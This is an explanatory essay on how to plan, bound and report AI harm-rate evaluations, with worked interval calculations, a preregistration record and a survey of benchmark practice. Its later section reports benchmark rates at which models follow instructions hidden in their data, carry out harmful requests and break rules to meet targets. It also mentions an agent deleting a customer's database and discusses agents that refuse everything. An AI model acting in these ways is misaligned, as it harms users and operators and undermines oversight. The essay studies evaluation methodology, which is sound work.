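Adding an assumption takes no effort, so it needs the most scrutiny. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to keep an assumption visible. The paper is concerned with how many people an action harms, which even a randomised trial usually can't identify. It describes the unknown link between each person's outcomes under two actions with a single number, ρ, and recommends a sensitivity analysis over the possible values of ρ.

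If the company reports an interval instead, its endpoints also have sampling error. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes this point about bounds on harm and advises treating them as an aid to decisions, not as a guarantee about individuals.

Sometimes the plan needs no repair. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) proves that benchmark evidence settles a decision exactly when no two worlds with the same evidence require different decisions. The chat-only plan gives an interval of 0.19% to 5.19%, so it is enough if the company's limit is 10% but not if it is 1%.

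The company can also publish the smaller claim its original plan supports, which is that about 0.2% of *chats* contain a harmful output, but the headline must also say "chats". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends publishing the claim that the evidence supports instead of the raw observation. For example, "No failures in 300 tests" would become "a harm rate below 1% on inputs like these, with 95% confidence".

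### More chats or some agent sessions

Suppose the company has tested 1,000 chats and found two harmful ones. It can now pay for 99,000 more chat tests or for 500 tests of randomly drawn agent sessions. If 10 of the 500 agent sessions are harmful, the estimated overall rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.29%.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 0.29% ± 0.27 points. The uncertainty has fallen from about 5 points to about half a point.

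That formula is unreliable when it rests on two harmful chats. An exact interval works directly from the probabilities of the counts. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would be improbable, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would be. To combine two intervals safely, the company can calculate each at 97.5% confidence, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 5%:

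- **Chats, 2 harmful in 1,000:** 0.017% to 0.81%
- **Agent sessions, 10 harmful in 500:** 0.86% to 3.91%

Weighting the limits by 0.95 and 0.05 gives a range of 0.06% to 0.96% for the overall rate. This range is wider than the half-point interval, especially at the upper end, which matters most for a safety claim.

| Tests | Estimate | Range for the overall rate, at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
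| The 1,000 chats already tested | None | 0.02% to 5.68% |
| Add 99,000 chats | None | 0.16% to 5.22% |
| Add 500 agent sessions | 0.29% | 0.06% to 0.96% |
| Add 500 agent sessions and 8,500 chats | 0.29% | 0.19% to 0.42% |

The second row assumes that the harmful share of chats stays at 0.2%. Testing the 500 agent sessions costs less than testing the 99,000 chats unless each session costs at least 198 times as much to test as a chat.

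Once the company has tested agent sessions, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chats, so it becomes worthwhile to test more chats. The last row has 9,500 chats and 500 agent sessions, the same proportions as in real use. With 19 harmful chats and 10 harmful agent sessions, the company can calculate one exact interval for 29 harmful sessions in 10,000.

### A one-page record

The company should write the plan down before it collects the data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks whether a public plan with the scope and intended claims existed before anyone built the evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds the history of pilot tests and a rule for refused or malformed responses, because researchers can otherwise choose the rule that gives the best result. A record for the running example could look like this:

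| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and earlier work | 31 October. A pilot of 1,000 chats found two harmful ones. The analysis will not reuse them. |
| Target quantity | The share of November customer sessions, on the October release with tools and the filter on, in which at least one output breaks the usage policy |
| Planned data | 9,500 chats and 500 agent sessions, drawn at random from November's logs, with full transcripts and the grader's verdicts. People label every flagged session and 1,000 random sessions that the grader passed, without seeing the verdicts. |
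| Missing data | Sessions with incomplete transcripts count as harmful when calculating the upper limit |
| Testable assumptions | The draw is random (read the code). The logs contain every session, and 95% are chats (compare with billing records). |
| Untestable assumption | The labellers recognise every kind of violation in the policy |
| Collision or argument | The chat-only plan had a collision: agent sessions could be 0% or 10% harmful. In the new plan, random draws from both kinds of session, corrected by the labels, determine the overall rate. |
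| Expected error | 0.19% to 0.42% if the grader catches 29 harmful sessions, plus an allowance for harm it missed |
| Permitted claims | Upper limit below 1%: "Fewer than 1% of November sessions broke our usage policy (95% confidence)." Upper limit of 1% or more: publish the interval and don't claim to meet the limit. No usable agent sessions: make a claim about chats only. |

The allowance for missed harm can decide the result, so it's better to know its effect in October than to argue about it in December. If the labellers find no violations among the 1,000 passed sessions, up to 0.37% of passed sessions could still contain one, and the overall upper limit is about 0.8%. One violation raises that limit to just under 1%. Two raise it to about 1.1%, and the company would lose its claim because the grader got two sessions wrong.

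If the tests use invented sessions instead of real logs, the record also needs to include an argument that the model behaves the same way in both. The TRACE audit can help supply that argument.

### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer can start by asking the company to describe an unacceptable system that would pass the planned tests. If the company says there isn't one, the reviewer should ask which systems it considered and who tried to think of them. The reviewer can also ask which assumption would weaken the claim most if it were false, and what result would stop the company from making the claim, since a study can't support a claim that the company would make whatever the result.

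After the study, the reviewer can compare the plan with what happened. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important medical information, makes this easy by publishing a table of its departures from the plan. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run and excluded pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 main responses got that evaluation, and 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. The departure is large, but because it is disclosed, readers can decide how much weight to give the results.

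Several signs suggest that someone filled in the record only because they had to:

- The target quantity is the metric under another name, such as "the harm rate on our benchmark".
- The record says "no collision found" but lists no systems and gives no argument.
- Every assumption is "reasonable", with no test and no account of what happens if it fails.
- All the permitted claims are good news.
- The record has no date, or a date after the first results.

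### How far current practice is from this

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only known, predefined risks and 79% rely mainly on pass/fail rates. Only 34% list the risks they leave out, although the review's checklist rates this as low effort. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

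Yu and colleagues also recommend weighting benchmark results by how often each category of request occurs in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refuses 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. By their formula, it would answer a self-harm request in about 0.001% of all queries and a request for sexual content in about 0.9%, roughly 800 times as often. The published table gives 0.12% for sexual content and 1.15% for violence, but the formula gives 0.9% and 0.15%, so the two entries appear to be swapped. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as real ones.

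Benchmarks for AI agents have a gap that the search for collisions would reveal quickly. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues compared, 24 measure only safety and not whether the agent is still useful. Those 24 can't distinguish a sound agent from one that refuses everything. The researchers also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. Three of the models show how much the results can differ:

| Model | Carries out harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Follows instructions hidden in its data (AgentDojo) | Breaks rules to meet targets (ODCV-Bench) |
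|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 12 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Across all four benchmarks, agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance (p = 0.94). Agreement was low partly because the fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, gave ten of the models a score of 0%. The benchmarks also measure different risks, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a company that calls its model "safer" based on one of them hasn't stated its target quantity.

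In August 2026, Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct published claims from Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI tests (*What Does an Evaluation License?*). They could analyse only 14 of 124 evaluations, because the other 110 lacked necessary evidence, such as the original outputs or the grader's decisions. Readers can't check a claim if nobody kept the data behind it, even if the original plan identified its target. The study covers one snapshot of the collection, so the share of evaluations that can be analysed may differ elsewhere.

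Even after the data are collected, a claim can depend on an unstated rule. Qin and Tong applied two documented ways of counting successful attacks to the same set of AgentDojo results. Under one rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under the other, the rates were 32.0% and 19.7%, so the ranking of those two models reversed. Claude 3.5 was the safest under both rules. A company could therefore claim first place for Claude 3.5 without choosing between the rules, but it would have to choose one to claim a full ranking.

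Claims that two models are equivalent have the same weakness. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would count as equivalent, and none came with the individual answers behind the claim. In Singh's test, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, yet 17.7% of the answers were right in one version and wrong in the other. The changes in each direction almost cancelled out, so they barely affected the overall scores. These claims were about accuracy, but a compressed model's refusals could change in the same way.

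A few researchers have built rules for withholding an answer into the evaluation itself. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (September 2026), Zhu and Chang tested a method for detecting faults in 24 parts of a simulated decision system at three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations. Their protocol withheld scores for 17 of these because the system had produced too little data there, and later withheld one more. It also lists the conclusions that each result does not support. For example, there were no false alarms in 20 parts of the system, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%, so the protocol allows the claim that the rate is below a preset limit of 20%, but not that it is below 5%.

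Zhu and Chang used one simulator and warn against copying their thresholds. They also point out that refusals to give a score may be concentrated in rarely used parts of a system, so that problems affecting few people never get evaluated. A company that adopts such a protocol should publish where it refused.

Official guidance is at an early stage. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, requested comments on draft guidance. Its request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results, red teaming or testing agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registering a plan in advance "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

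### The cost in time

A team with only three days to test a model before release should start straight away, without the identifiability check, if it is looking for examples of dangerous behaviour. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a customer's database proves that this can happen, however the team chose its tests. The check matters when the team wants to report a rate, an effect or the absence of a problem.

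The time the check takes also varies. In the running example, it is one line of algebra and saves the company from buying 99,000 uninformative tests. A plan that needs a causal graph and a simulation could take weeks. A team in a hurry can at least write down the target quantity and the permitted claims before it sees any results, which takes minutes. It should also take a little time to decide what to log, because it may not be able to recover blocked attempts or discarded outputs later.

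Researchers can still do exploratory work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* separates it from tests of a fixed hypothesis and asks only that researchers disclose it. Someone who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. Experiments on AI models are so cheap that researchers can run many unsuccessful versions without anyone noticing.

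The objection is stronger about benefits, because nobody has shown that a record like this leads to better decisions. Qin and Tong say they can't estimate from their census how many of the 110 failures a better release process would prevent, and they propose a trial comparing audit times and changed decisions with and without such a process. Yu and colleagues also worry that demanding standards will favour research groups with more money. Until someone runs such a trial, it seems sensible to match the paperwork to the stakes. A company should complete the full record before it publishes a harm rate or bases a release on one, while an internal experiment needs only a line for the target quantity and a line for what the result would show.
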